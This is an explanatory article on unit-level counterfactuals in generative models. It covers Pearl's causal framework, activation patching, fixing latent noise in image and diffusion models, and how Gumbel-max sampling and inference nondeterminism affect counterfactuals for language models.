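# Unit-level counterfactuals in generative models: changing one output by fixing the noise and overriding internal variables

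## What a counterfactual for a single generated output is

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of examples to produce new images or texts of the same kind. An image generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, while a language model computes a probability for every possible next word and picks one with a random draw. Changing the random numbers produces a different picture or text, and reusing the same numbers reproduces the original output.

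Because of this repeatability, a researcher can keep the random numbers behind one output, change something inside the program and run it again. The new output is what that same picture or text would have been with the change in place. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose theory of causation supplies most of the vocabulary, calls this a unit-level counterfactual. It is counterfactual because it concerns something that did not happen, and unit-level because it concerns one case instead of an average over many. Researchers use the method to find out what the parts of a trained model contribute to its outputs and to edit single images.

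### Generators, activations and patching

A *generator* is a trained model treated as a function from random numbers to an output, with any prompt or class label (such as "ostrich") held fixed. The *latent noise* is all the random numbers that, together with the fixed input and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), determine one output. A *unit* is one particular value of the latent noise, and it yields one output.

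A neural network computes the output from the noise in a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The results are the layer's *activations*. Convolutional networks, which are common in image generation, arrange their activations in *channels*. A channel is a grid of activations, something like a coarse picture, produced by applying the same learned filter at different places. A language model has a vector of activations for each token (a word or word fragment) at each layer. Channels, vectors and directions within vectors are all *internal variables*, quantities that the model computes on the way from noise to output.

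Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can read these numbers and replace them. A popular way to do this is *activation patching*, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching* as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from an earlier run on a different input. It is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention.

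*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates the technique with two prompts and three runs. In the first two runs, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third run, the model receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter replaces the activation at one layer and one word position with the activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough, in this context, to carry the difference between the two prompts. If nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere. A single patch is seldom conclusive, so researchers repeat the test across layers, positions and pairs of prompts. A patch can cover a whole layer, a single neuron or, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) stresses, a subspace that spans many neurons. *Mechanistic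 Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists zeros, averages over many samples and random noise as alternatives to activations from another run.

Patching changes the inside of the model, which is one half of a counterfactual for a single output. That half is enough in the Eiffel Tower example, because the experimenter looks only at how strongly the model favours each answer, which involves no random draw. When a model draws its words or pixels at random, changing either an activation or the draw can change the output, so the experimenter has to keep the draw fixed to see the effect of changing the activation.

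### Pearl's structural causal model

Pearl's theory describes a system as a set of assignments. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model by four components: background variables U, determined by factors outside the model; variables V, determined by the model; one function for each V, which computes its value from some of the other Vs and some of the Us; and a probability distribution over the Us. Pearl calls the Us exogenous and the Vs endogenous. Once the Us have values, the functions determine every V, provided that no variable depends on itself through a loop.

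The functions run in one direction, from cause to effect. *The Causal Foundations of Structural Equation Modeling* (Pearl, 2011) gives the example of a symptom y that depends on a disease x and other factors u, so that y = βx + u. Algebra also allows this equation to be solved for x, which would make it seem that suppressing the symptom reduces the disease. Pearl therefore suggests writing y := βx + u, where the assignment sign means that y is computed from x and never the reverse.

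To *override* a variable is to replace its function with another value or rule while leaving all the other functions unchanged. Pearl calls this an intervention and writes do(X = x) when the new value is a constant. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use the name autonomy for the assumption that interfering with one function leaves the others intact. This assumption can fail in medicine, where a patient who receives a drug may change her habits or report her symptoms differently, and then the old function no longer produces the outcome.

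A generator fits this scheme closely. The latent noise variables are the Us, the internal variables are the Vs, and the functions are known because they are in the program's code. Autonomy holds by construction because replacing one line of the program leaves the others unchanged, although later layers may then receive values that never occur in ordinary operation.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

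Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what one observation suggests about another, intervention concerns what happens if somebody acts, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a case whose actual outcome is already known. Bareinboim and colleagues use a small invented model of a drug to show that the answers at these levels can differ widely. In the model, a quarter of the population has a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others, and physicians tend to prescribe it when they see a symptom that only resistant people show.

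Among patients who took the drug, 74 per cent survived, compared with 32 per cent of those who did not. This association misleadingly suggests that the drug helps, because most of the people who took it were resistant anyway. As an intervention, the drug does harm on average, because only 25 per cent would survive if an official gave it to everybody, against 40 per cent if she withheld it from everybody. The counterfactual question is how many of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug. The answer is about 2 per cent, since nearly all of them lacked the resistance.

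No trial could have measured that 2 per cent, because the patients in question are dead. Average death rates don't determine it either. Pearl notes that if equal shares of patients die in both arms of a trial, the drug may have had no effect on anyone, or it may have killed some patients who would have lived and saved as many who would have died.

Wang and colleagues borrow an example from the literature in which the interventional and counterfactual effects differ as much as possible. A player is offered $10,000 for correctly guessing a coin flip, guesses heads, and loses. As a policy, guessing tails is no better than guessing heads, so the interventional effect is zero. But this coin landed tails, so guessing tails on this flip would have won the player $10,000.

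In a generative model, latent noise supplies the randomness, as a coin flip would. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, point out that intervening on a model only lets one sample new outputs, unrelated to the old ones. A researcher who alters a language model and samples a thousand new texts learns how its texts change in general. To learn what one particular sentence would have looked like, she needs the noise values that produced it.

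### Abduction, action, prediction

*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) lists the three steps of Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual question. *Abduction* infers the noise from the observed facts, *action* overrides the chosen variable, and *prediction* runs the modified model on the inferred noise. The procedure answers a question about intervention if we skip abduction, and one about association if we skip action.

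In Pearl's example, a student called Joe has a study time equal to 0.5 times the help he receives, plus a personal factor. His exam score equals 0.7 times the help, plus 0.4 times the study time, plus another personal factor. Joe received help of 0.5, studied for 1 and scored 1.5. The counterfactual question is what he would have scored had he studied twice as long.

Abduction solves the equations for Joe's personal factors, which are 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 for studying and 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.75 for the exam. Action sets the study time to 2 and discards the rule that normally computes it. Prediction then gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.9. The answer is about Joe rather than students in general because his personal factors are the same in the real exam and the imagined one.

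The observations in this case leave only one possible value for the noise, so the counterfactual is a single number. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) makes the same point about a similar small model. Often, though, several noise values fit the observations. Abduction then returns a probability distribution over those values, and the counterfactual is also a distribution.

Pearl also asks what Joe would have scored with no help, but with the study time he would have put in under a help level of 1. That study time is 0.5 × 1 + 0.75 = 1.25, so his score would have been 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.75 = 1.25. With no help and the study time he would have put in without it, he would have scored 1.05. The difference of 0.20 is the part of the effect of help that passes through studying. Activation patching has the same form, because the model receives the Colosseum prompt while one activation takes the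 value it would have had under the Eiffel Tower prompt. *PatchLens* presents patching as an application of causal mediation analysis, the study of effects that pass through an intermediate variable.

### Potential outcomes and the outcome nobody sees

Many statisticians express these ideas in the *potential outcomes* framework, which Jerzy Neyman introduced for randomised experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin later extended to observational studies. In this framework, every individual has one outcome under treatment, Y(1), and one without it, Y(0), and the individual effect is the difference between them. In Pearl's framework, one computes these outcomes by setting the treatment to 1 or 0 while keeping the individual's noise fixed. Pearl considers the two frameworks logically equivalent. Wang and colleagues give the same derivation but are more cautious, and describe translations between causal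 frameworks as sometimes inherently limited.

Each individual either receives the treatment or does not, so one of the two outcomes is never observed. Wang and colleagues, following the statistician Paul Holland, call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. It is why so many empirical studies settle for averages. A randomised trial can estimate the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a population, but it cannot show that difference in any one person. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's levels, explains that nobody can rerun a drug experiment on the same subjects as if they had never had the drug.

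A researcher who has kept a generator's latent noise can run the experiment again on the same unit. She runs the model once untouched and once with the override, and so observes both outcomes. Bareinboim and colleagues remark in a footnote that anyone who has the mechanisms themselves can compute any causal quantity directly or by simulation. They had molecular biology and Newtonian physics in mind, and they regard such complete knowledge as essentially hopeless in many practical settings. But a researcher normally has it for a neural network whose weights and code are available. Pearl also has it for his invented students, because he wrote the model. He can list the scores of ten students both with and without help, whereas an experimenter would see only one score per student.

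Two requirements of the potential outcomes framework that cause problems elsewhere are also easier to meet here. The first is that the treatment must have only one version. Obesity, which Wang and colleagues mention as a cause of heart disease, is a standard example of a treatment without a clear definition. An instruction such as "make this face older" is vague in the same way, since many different changes inside a model could count as carrying it out, but "set this channel to zero" specifies a single change. The second requirement is that treating one individual must not affect another. Vaccination violates this requirement because one person's vaccine also protects others, but separate runs of a program do not affect each other.

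Computing the counterfactual requires the noise that produced the original output. If nobody recorded it, it has to be recovered from the output by abduction, which is easy for some models but not for others. The rerun also gives information only about the generator, and doesn't establish how a real face would have differed under a corresponding change in the world.

### The definition for a generator

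Pearl defines the value that Y would have had in unit u, had X been x, as the solution for Y when the model is modified to set X to x and u is kept the same. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues applied this definition to image generators in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (2018; published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020). They treat the network as a structural causal model with latent variables z, a chosen set of internal variables (typically the channels of one hidden layer) and an output. All assignments are deterministic, so z fully determines the internal variables and the output. The internal variables need not have noise terms of their own, which is unusual in causal inference but natural for a network in which noise enters at the first layer and everything after is computed from it.

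Let g(z) be the output of the original generator for the unit z, and let E be a subset of the generator's internal variables. Let h be the set of replacements that gives each variable in E a new assignment. The unit-level counterfactual is g_h(z), the output of the modified generator for the same z.

The replacement h may be a constant, such as zero, or a rule that depends on z, such as half the value the variable would otherwise have. Variables outside E keep their assignments, so those later in the network are recomputed from the inputs they receive after the override. The noise stays the same. Besserve and colleagues note that this definition agrees with that of a potential outcome, and they interpret the difference g_h(z) − g(z) as a causal effect for one unit.

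Besserve and colleagues also give a version that starts from an output y instead of its noise. If no two units produce the same output, one can invert the generator to recover z from y, then apply the modified generator to z. They call the resulting map from old outputs to new ones a counterfactual mapping. It combines abduction, action and prediction in one formula, with abduction reduced to inverting a function. Neither version guarantees that the original generator could have produced the new output.

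### A generator with two pixels

Several operations resemble a unit-level counterfactual without being one, and a generator small enough for mental arithmetic is enough to tell them apart. Its latent noise consists of two independent numbers, Z1 and Z2, each uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. It has two internal variables, and its output consists of two pixels:

- V1 := 2 × Z1
- V2 := Z1 + Z2
- output := (V1 + V2, V2)

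For the unit z = (0.5, 0.2), V1 is 1.0 and V2 is 0.7, so the output is (1.7, 0.7). Suppose that a researcher wants to know about V1 = 0. She can arrive there in four ways, with four different results:

| Operation | Noise | Rule for V1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | (0.5, 0.2) | 2 × Z1 | (1.7, 0.7) |
| Unit-level counterfactual | (0.5, 0.2) | 0 | (0.7, 0.7) |
| Edit of the latent input | (0, 0.2) | 2 × Z1 | (0.2, 0.2) |
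| Population-level intervention | fresh for each run | 0 | mean (1, 1) |
| Selection of runs with V1 near 0 | fresh for each run | 2 × Z1 | mean near (0.5, 0.5) |

The unit-level counterfactual overrides V1 with 0 and keeps the noise. V2 does not depend on V1, so it stays at 0.7. The first pixel falls by 1.0 and the second does not change. This difference is V1's contribution to this image. Halving V1 instead would give (1.2, 0.7). If the researcher had only the image, they could recover the noise before applying the override. The difference between the pixels is V1 = 1.0, so Z1 = 0.5, and Z2 = 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

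Editing the latent input keeps the generator fixed and changes the noise so that V1 equals 0, which requires Z1 = 0. Z1 also feeds V2, so the second pixel drops as well, from 0.7 to 0.2. The result is an ordinary output of the unmodified generator, but it belongs to a different unit. Philosophers call this reasoning backtracking because it keeps the laws fixed and revises the starting conditions to make the supposition true. It can be a good way to edit an image, but it fails as a test of what V1 does because the change in the output mixes the effects of V1 and V2.

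The population-level intervention sets V1 to 0 and draws new noise for every run. Both pixels then equal V2, the sum of two fresh uniform numbers, so the outputs spread along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (2, 2) with their mean at (1, 1). The unmodified generator has a mean of (2, 1), so the override lowers the first pixel by 1 on average. This distribution is not specific to the image (1.7, 0.7). The average also doesn't show how much the effect varies between units, because the override lowers the first pixel by 2 × Z1, which ranges from 0 to 2. The unit (0.5, 0.2) loses exactly the average amount only because its Z1 equals the mean, and the unit (0.9, 0.2) would lose 1.8.

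Selecting runs in which V1 happens to be close to 0, without intervening, shows only an association, because it also selects runs in which Z1 is close to 0. In those runs V2 roughly equals Z2, and the mean output is near (0.5, 0.5), half of what the intervention gives.

### Counterfactual explanations

In machine learning, the phrase "counterfactual explanation" usually refers to classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. It means a small change to an input that would have changed its category, which differs from the sense of counterfactual used here. For example, a loan applicant might have been approved with a somewhat higher income. Suppose a classifier labels a two-pixel image "bright" whenever the pixels add up to more than 2.2. The image (1.7, 0.7) is bright because its pixels add up to 2.4. The smallest change that removes the label lowers each pixel by 0.1, to (1.6, 0.6).

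Such a search starts from the desired verdict and works back to a change in the input, whereas a unit-level counterfactual starts from a change inside the generator and works forward to whatever output follows. The search adjusts the pixels directly, regardless of how the image was produced, so it needs no latent noise and no internal variable to override. It finds the classifier's boundary near that image. Overriding V1 also happens to remove the label, since the pixels of (0.7, 0.7) add up to 1.4, but that was not the purpose of the override, and the definition of a unit-level counterfactual does not require the change to be small.

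## Separating the model's randomness from its computation

To keep the noise fixed, a researcher needs an exact record of the random numbers that went into the original output. She can test the record by rerunning the model without any override. If the rerun differs from the original in even one pixel or word, either the record is incomplete or the computer does not repeat the arithmetic exactly. Either fault spoils the comparison with an overridden run, because part of the difference would have appeared without the override.

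### Image generators with a latent vector

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which learns to make images, and a second network, which learns to tell them from real ones. The two compete during training, and engineers then discard the second network. The generator turns a latent vector, often a list of 128 or 512 random numbers, into an image in a single pass. In a plain GAN, this vector contains all of the latent noise.

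Some GANs also draw random numbers in later layers. Nvidia's face generator StyleGAN, for example, adds a grid of random numbers after each convolution. The latent vector controls the face's pose and features, while the grids affect details such as the position of individual hairs. A researcher who saves only the vector gets the same face with slightly different hair. To avoid this, she can save the grids too or set them to the same constants in both runs.

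The decoder network of a variational autoencoder (VAE) also computes an image from a latent vector. It outputs a probability distribution for each pixel. Most users display the mean of each distribution, so the latent vector again determines the image. If they sample the pixels instead, the noise includes one random number per pixel value in addition to the latent noise. Hierarchical VAEs draw random numbers at several layers, and each draw depends on the earlier ones.

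When a model draws random numbers at several layers, the researcher needs to store the noise itself, not the values computed from it. Suppose a layer computes an internal variable v := m + s × n, where m and s come from earlier layers and the latent noise n is a standard normal random number. In the original run m is 2, s is 0.5 and n is 1, so v is 2.5. An override in an earlier layer then raises m to 3. If the researcher stored n, the rerun gives v = 3.5 and the effect of the override reaches v. If she stored v and resets it to 2.5, she overrides this layer as well and blocks the effect she wanted to see.

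Dropout and batch normalisation can make a generator random or unstable even without an explicit noise input. During training, dropout switches off randomly chosen activations, and batch normalisation rescales activations using averages over all the images in the batch. Both normally become fixed operations after training. If a program leaves them in training mode, the output depends on the dropout choices and the other images in the batch as well as the latent vector.

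### Diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from a grid of pure noise and turns it into an image over many steps. At each step, a network estimates the noise in the current grid, and a formula called the sampler computes the next, slightly cleaner grid. Some samplers add new random numbers at every step and others add none. Users can often switch between the two kinds without changing the network.

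Let x_t be the grid with t steps to go and e the network's estimate of the noise in it. Let a_t be the share of the clean image in the grid's variance, which the designers fix in advance and which rises towards 1 as t falls. Two widely used samplers both begin by estimating the clean image c:

c = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) × e) / √a_t

Song, Meng and Ermon introduced the DDIM sampler in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020). It mixes the estimated clean image with a smaller amount of the same estimated noise:

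x_(t−1) = √a_(t−1) × c + √(1 − a_(t−1)) × e

The DDPM sampler, from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) by Ho, Jain and Abbeel, replaces some of the estimated noise with a new random grid n_t. In the same notation, and with one of the two noise levels that Ho and colleagues tried, the update is:

x_(t−1) = √a_(t−1) × c + √(1 − a_(t−1) − s_t²) × e + s_t × n_t

Here s_t² = (1 − a_(t−1)) / (1 − a_t) × (1 − a_t / a_(t−1)). Setting s_t to zero turns the second formula into the first.

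With DDIM, the starting grid determines the image. With DDPM, the latent noise consists of the starting grid and every n_t. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and added no noise at the last one. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a researcher would have to record 3,072 random numbers under DDIM and about 3 million under DDPM.

A single-pixel example shows why the later noise also has to be fixed. Let x_t = 1, e = 0.5, a_t = 0.36 and a_(t−1) = 0.64. The estimate of the clean pixel is (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 1. DDIM then gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 every time, while DDPM gives about 0.97 + 0.50 × n_t. If n_t stays the same, an override that lowers e to 0.3 raises the DDPM result by about 0.15. With two independent draws of n_t, the results differ by more than half a unit on average, so the effect of the override would be hard to distinguish from random variation.

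Under DDIM, the same override raises the pixel by only about 0.09. The network, the starting grid and the change to e are identical, but DDIM uses a different formula to carry the change forward. A counterfactual for a diffusion model therefore depends on the sampler, so a researcher who reports one has to name the sampler and its settings.

### Random token choice and Gumbel-max

A language model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Both steps are deterministic. Randomness enters when a sampling rule picks a token according to these probabilities, which happens at every position in the text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so under it the model has no latent noise.

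A simple way to sample a token is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, each as long as its token's probability. For each position, the sampler draws one uniform random number from the interval and picks the token whose segment contains it. Statisticians call this inverse-CDF sampling, after the cumulative distribution function. It requires the tokens to be in some order.

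For each token i in the vocabulary, Gumbel-max draws a uniform random number u_i, computes the Gumbel noise G_i = −log(−log u_i) and adds it to the token's logit. It then picks the token with the largest sum. A short calculation proves that it picks each token with the probability the model assigns to it.

The quantity X_i = −log u_i has an exponential distribution, so it exceeds any positive number x with probability e^(−x). The Gumbel noise, −log(−log u_i), equals −log X_i. A token's logit equals log p_i plus a constant that is the same for all tokens, so the constant doesn't affect which token has the largest sum of logit and noise. Without the constant, the sum is log p_i − log X_i = log(p_i / X_i), which is largest for the token with the smallest value of T_i = X_i / p_i.

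Each T_i exceeds t with probability e^(−p_i t), and its density is p_i e^(−p_i t). Token i has the smallest value if every other T_j exceeds T_i. The exponents add up, and because the probabilities sum to 1, the chance of this is

∫ p_i e^(−p_i t) × (product over j ≠ i of e^(−p_j t)) dt = p_i ∫ e^(−t) dt = p_i.

Gumbel-max therefore picks each token with exactly its softmax probability.

Ravfogel and colleagues use this rule to write a language model as a structural causal model:

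- The noise variable U_t(w) is an independent Gumbel number for each position t and each token w.
- The logits are H_t := E × h(W_1, ..., W_(t−1)) + b, where h is the network that turns the text so far into a vector, and E and b convert that vector into one logit per token.
- The next token is W_t := the w with the largest H_t(w) + U_t(w).

The network's weights, along with E and b, also count as endogenous variables with constant values, so retraining a model or editing its weights is an override, just as changing an activation is. The standard definition of a structural causal model allows only finitely many variables, but a text has no maximum length, so Ravfogel and colleagues extend the definition to infinitely many. Each variable depends only on earlier ones, so every set of noise values still produces exactly one text. Once the model generates the end-of-text token, all later positions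 repeat it.

Many systems sample only from a subset of tokens, such as the 50 most probable. This fits the same model, because the system can set the logits of all other tokens to a very low number before it adds the noise. The restriction is then part of the computation, and the noise is unchanged.

### Equal probabilities, different counterfactuals

Inverse-CDF sampling and Gumbel-max produce texts with the same probabilities, so they can't be distinguished by any amount of sampled text. The choice between them doesn't affect answers to questions about association or intervention, but it matters for counterfactuals because the sampling rule determines how the token chosen without the override is related to the token chosen with it.

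Suppose a model samples token A, B or C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an override changes these to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The original output was C, and nobody recorded the random numbers. Which token would the overridden model have produced with the same noise?

Inverse-CDF sampling in the order A, B, C assigns token C the segment from 0.8 to 1. If the model sampled C, the uniform random number must have been in that segment. After the override, A extends from 0 to 0.3, B from 0.3 to 0.8, and C again from 0.8 to 1, so the same number is certain to produce C.

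If the tokens are ordered A, C, B, then C originally occupies the segment from 0.5 to 0.7. After the override, A ends at 0.3, C ends at 0.5, and B occupies the rest. Every number that could have produced C now produces B, so the counterfactual is B with certainty.

Under Gumbel-max, C was chosen because T_C = X_C / 0.2 was smaller than X_A / 0.5 and X_B / 0.3. It stays the choice if T_C is also smaller than X_A / 0.3 and X_B / 0.5. Taken together, the conditions require both X_A and X_B to exceed 0.5 × T_C. The probability of C in both runs is

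∫ 0.2 e^(−0.2t) × e^(−0.5t) × e^(−0.5t) dt = 0.2 / 1.2 = 1/6.

The original model chooses C with probability 0.2, so given that it did, C stays with probability (1/6) / 0.2 = 5/6. Token A cannot replace C, because A already had a larger T and the override raises it further by lowering A's probability. B therefore replaces C with the remaining probability of 1/6. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) gives a general formula for the probability of C in both runs, which also comes to 1/6 here.

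A system could also use one set of random numbers for the original logits and an unrelated set for any other logits. Every probability would still be correct, but the observed token would carry no information about the counterfactual one. The last column of the table gives the probability that the override leaves the token unchanged, whichever token it was.

| Sampling rule | C stays | C becomes B | C becomes A | Any token stays |
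|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CDF, order A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Inverse CDF, order A, C, B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Gumbel-max | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Unrelated draws before and after | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

The disagreement is this large because the observed token was improbable. If a token has probability p before an override and q after it, the chance that it appears in both runs is between p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of p and q. Dividing by p gives the possible range for the counterfactual probability. For C the range is 0 to 1. For a token with probability 0.9 before and 0.8 after, it is only 0.78 to 0.89. The sampling rule makes little difference where a model is confident both before and after an override, but it can decide the result where several continuations are plausible.

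If the sampling rule is known, recording the noise removes the uncertainty. A researcher who knows the system ran Gumbel-max and has saved the Gumbel numbers can add them to the new logits and see whether the result is C or B. The 5/6 figure applies when she has only the token. The saved numbers don't help unless she also knows the rule that used them.

### Reasons for choosing a sampling rule

Researchers first had to choose a rule for how noise determines the outcome in fields where the actual rule cannot be observed. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) studied how individual patients would have fared if a computer program had selected their treatment. Their model gave only the probabilities of a patient moving between health states.

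They illustrate why this is not enough with four outcomes whose probabilities an intervention changes from 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the observed outcome is the second, inverse-CDF sampling in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives the third as the counterfactual. This is odd, since the intervention made the third outcome less likely and left the second as likely as before. Swapping the last two outcomes in the order gives the fourth instead.

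To exclude such results, Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called *counterfactual stability*. Under this condition, an intervention can change the observed outcome i to another outcome j only if it multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i.

Gumbel-max satisfies this condition because the Gumbel numbers stay fixed, so j can overtake i only if j's logit rises relative to i's. For variables with two possible outcomes, stability implies an assumption from epidemiology called monotonicity, under which a treatment that helps on average never harms anyone. Monotonicity determines the counterfactual when there are two outcomes, but with three or more, different counterfactuals can satisfy stability.

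The three-token example shows how much stability leaves open. The override multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by 0.6, 1.67 and 1. Given that C was observed, stability rules out A but doesn't determine how the probability is split between B and C. Both inverse-CDF orders satisfy stability here, even though one always keeps C and the other never does. Stability therefore excludes some strange results, but it isn't enough to derive the figure of 5/6.

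Ravfogel and colleagues also argue for Gumbel-max from the theory of choice. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone described a decision as a comparison of noisy impressions. Each option has a fixed value plus an independent random disturbance, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Thurstone used normally distributed disturbances, but if there are more than two options and the choices have to follow softmax probabilities, the disturbances must have a Gumbel distribution. Gumbel-max is therefore the only rule of Thurstone's kind that reproduces a language model's softmax probabilities. Ravfogel and colleagues call this an appeal to precedent, which is fair, since other kinds of sampler can produce the same probabilities. A more practical advantage is that Gumbel-max doesn't depend on the arbitrary order of tokens in the vocabulary.

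Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, criticise stability with a medical example. Without treatment, patients have a bad, better or best outcome with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and with treatment the probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. One patient had the "better" outcome without treatment. Since treatment lowers the probability of "better" and leaves that of "bad" unchanged, stability allows a counterfactual in which treatment gives this patient a bad outcome, and Gumbel-max gives that outcome a probability of about 6 per cent. Stability treats outcomes as unordered labels, which is reasonable for tokens but can contradict what people know about a disease.

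Haugh and Singal instead calculate the highest and lowest answers that any mechanism with the right probabilities could give. They apply this method to the case of a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans, where a court has to judge how likely she would have been to survive with them. They can narrow the range by also assuming stability, which means that better care never worsens an outcome. They also show that Gumbel-max is not the only mechanism that satisfies stability, which settles a question Oberst and Sontag had left open.

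The cancer model has only seven states and seven possible observations, yet a general formulation of the calculation would contain more than 10^41 variables. Haugh and Singal reduced this to 16,124 by removing impossible transitions. For a single token, the simple formula above gives the range, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and texts several hundred tokens long would need far greater simplifications.

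Lorberbom and colleagues instead optimise the sampling rule within a flexible family that includes Gumbel-max, while keeping all probabilities correct. The training objective can be, for example, to make estimates of a treatment's effect vary as little as possible. The trained rules gave less variable estimates than Gumbel-max and other fixed rules, even for questions that had not appeared in training. This helps when estimating an average effect from few samples. It is a weaker reason to believe the answer about one case, because the researcher chose the rule for convenience.

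Gumbel-max does not keep outcomes unchanged as often as possible. In the three-token example, it leaves the token unchanged with probability 0.77, while the maximum possible is 0.80. The maximum is never more than twice the Gumbel-max probability. No single rule can reach the maximum for every pair of distributions over three outcomes, so even the aim of changing outcomes as rarely as possible does not identify a best rule.

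### The rule an inference engine runs

A language model's sampler is code that someone wrote, unlike the process that determines whether a patient recovers. If the sampler runs Gumbel-max, then the counterfactual under Gumbel-max is a fact about that program. A researcher who only assumes Gumbel-max for a text from an unknown system should say that the counterfactual rests on a convention.

vLLM is a widely used open-source inference engine, which is software that runs trained language models and serves their outputs. Its documentation lists a routine for ordinary processors as Gumbel-max sampling with separate pseudorandom noise for each token. Other code in vLLM's *topk topp sampler* computes the token probabilities, draws an exponential random number for each token, divides the probability by that number and picks the largest quotient. This is the p_i / X_i of the derivation above, so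 it is Gumbel-max without the logarithms. A copy of the documentation for a graphics-processor routine in vLLM shows the textbook version, which adds −log(−log r) to the logits and takes the maximum. For these routines, the 5/6 in the example follows from the code.

The sampling rule can still depend on the settings. According to a comment in vLLM's code, on Nvidia graphics processors the engine uses its own routine rather than one from FlashInfer, a separate library, when it does not need to sort the tokens. Restricting the choice to the most probable tokens can require sorting, so changing that restriction may also change the sampling rule. Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, also changes the rule. A small model proposes tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them at random so that the final probabilities equal those of the large model. The distribution of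 texts is therefore the same as with Gumbel-max, but the random numbers play a different role.

Documentation does not always identify the rule. NVIDIA's *core.inference.sampling.torch_sampling*, part of its Megatron Core software, describes its sampler as a call to torch.multinomial, a function in the machine-learning library PyTorch. The function's name specifies only the distribution of the result. To find the rule, a researcher has to read the code for the version of PyTorch she uses.

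She also needs the settings for the steps that change the logits before the random draw. In vLLM, these steps include removing forbidden words, adding biases to chosen tokens and applying penalties. They are deterministic given the settings and the text so far, and they count as computation in the model by Ravfogel and colleagues. But a rerun with a different penalty would give a different text from the same noise.

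*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) generates improved versions of student essays by replaying Gumbel noise under a new prompt. It multiplies the noise by a factor β, and higher values keep the new text closer to the original. Multiplying the noise by β leads to the same choice as dividing the logits by β, which is how the temperature setting works. With β = 2, the result is therefore what the model would have written under the new prompt at double the temperature. This can be useful for teaching, but only β = 1 isolates the effect of the prompt.

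### Rounding errors and exact replay

Even a complete record of the noise does not guarantee an identical rerun. The shortest record is a *seed*, the starting number from which a computer generates a sequence of pseudorandom numbers. A seed is enough if the rerun uses the same generator and draws the numbers in the same order. PyTorch does not guarantee the same results across versions or processor types, even with identical seeds. An experimenter who has to move between machines is safer storing the random numbers themselves. For a text of 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that means storing 50 million Gumbel numbers.

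When a server handles several users at once, a request with a fixed seed could also receive different noise depending on the other requests in its batch. vLLM can give each request its own random number generator, but one version of its CPU sampling routine uses these generators only if every request in the batch has one. Otherwise, it samples the entire batch without them.

Rounding also affects the logits. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Graphics processors split large sums into parts, and the split can depend on how many requests they process together. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Converting the final logits to a more precise format does not undo the rounding in earlier layers.

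In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 answers to the same prompt with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, and got 80 different texts. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens and then began to diverge, mainly because the number of requests in a batch varied. After they rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical, although generation was slower.

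In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also used greedy decoding and varied the batch size and the type and number of graphics processors. The accuracy of one reasoning model changed by up to 9 percentage points. Small rounding errors can have this effect because each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different token can change the rest of the text. In an image generator, the same errors usually change pixel values only slightly.

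Gumbel noise does not remove this problem. A rounding error can change the chosen token when the two largest sums of logit and noise differ by less than the error. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the two largest sums are within 0.01 of each other in about 0.6 per cent of draws. In a text of 500 tokens with similar uncertainty throughout, roughly three choices would be that close, and changing one is enough to change the text that follows.

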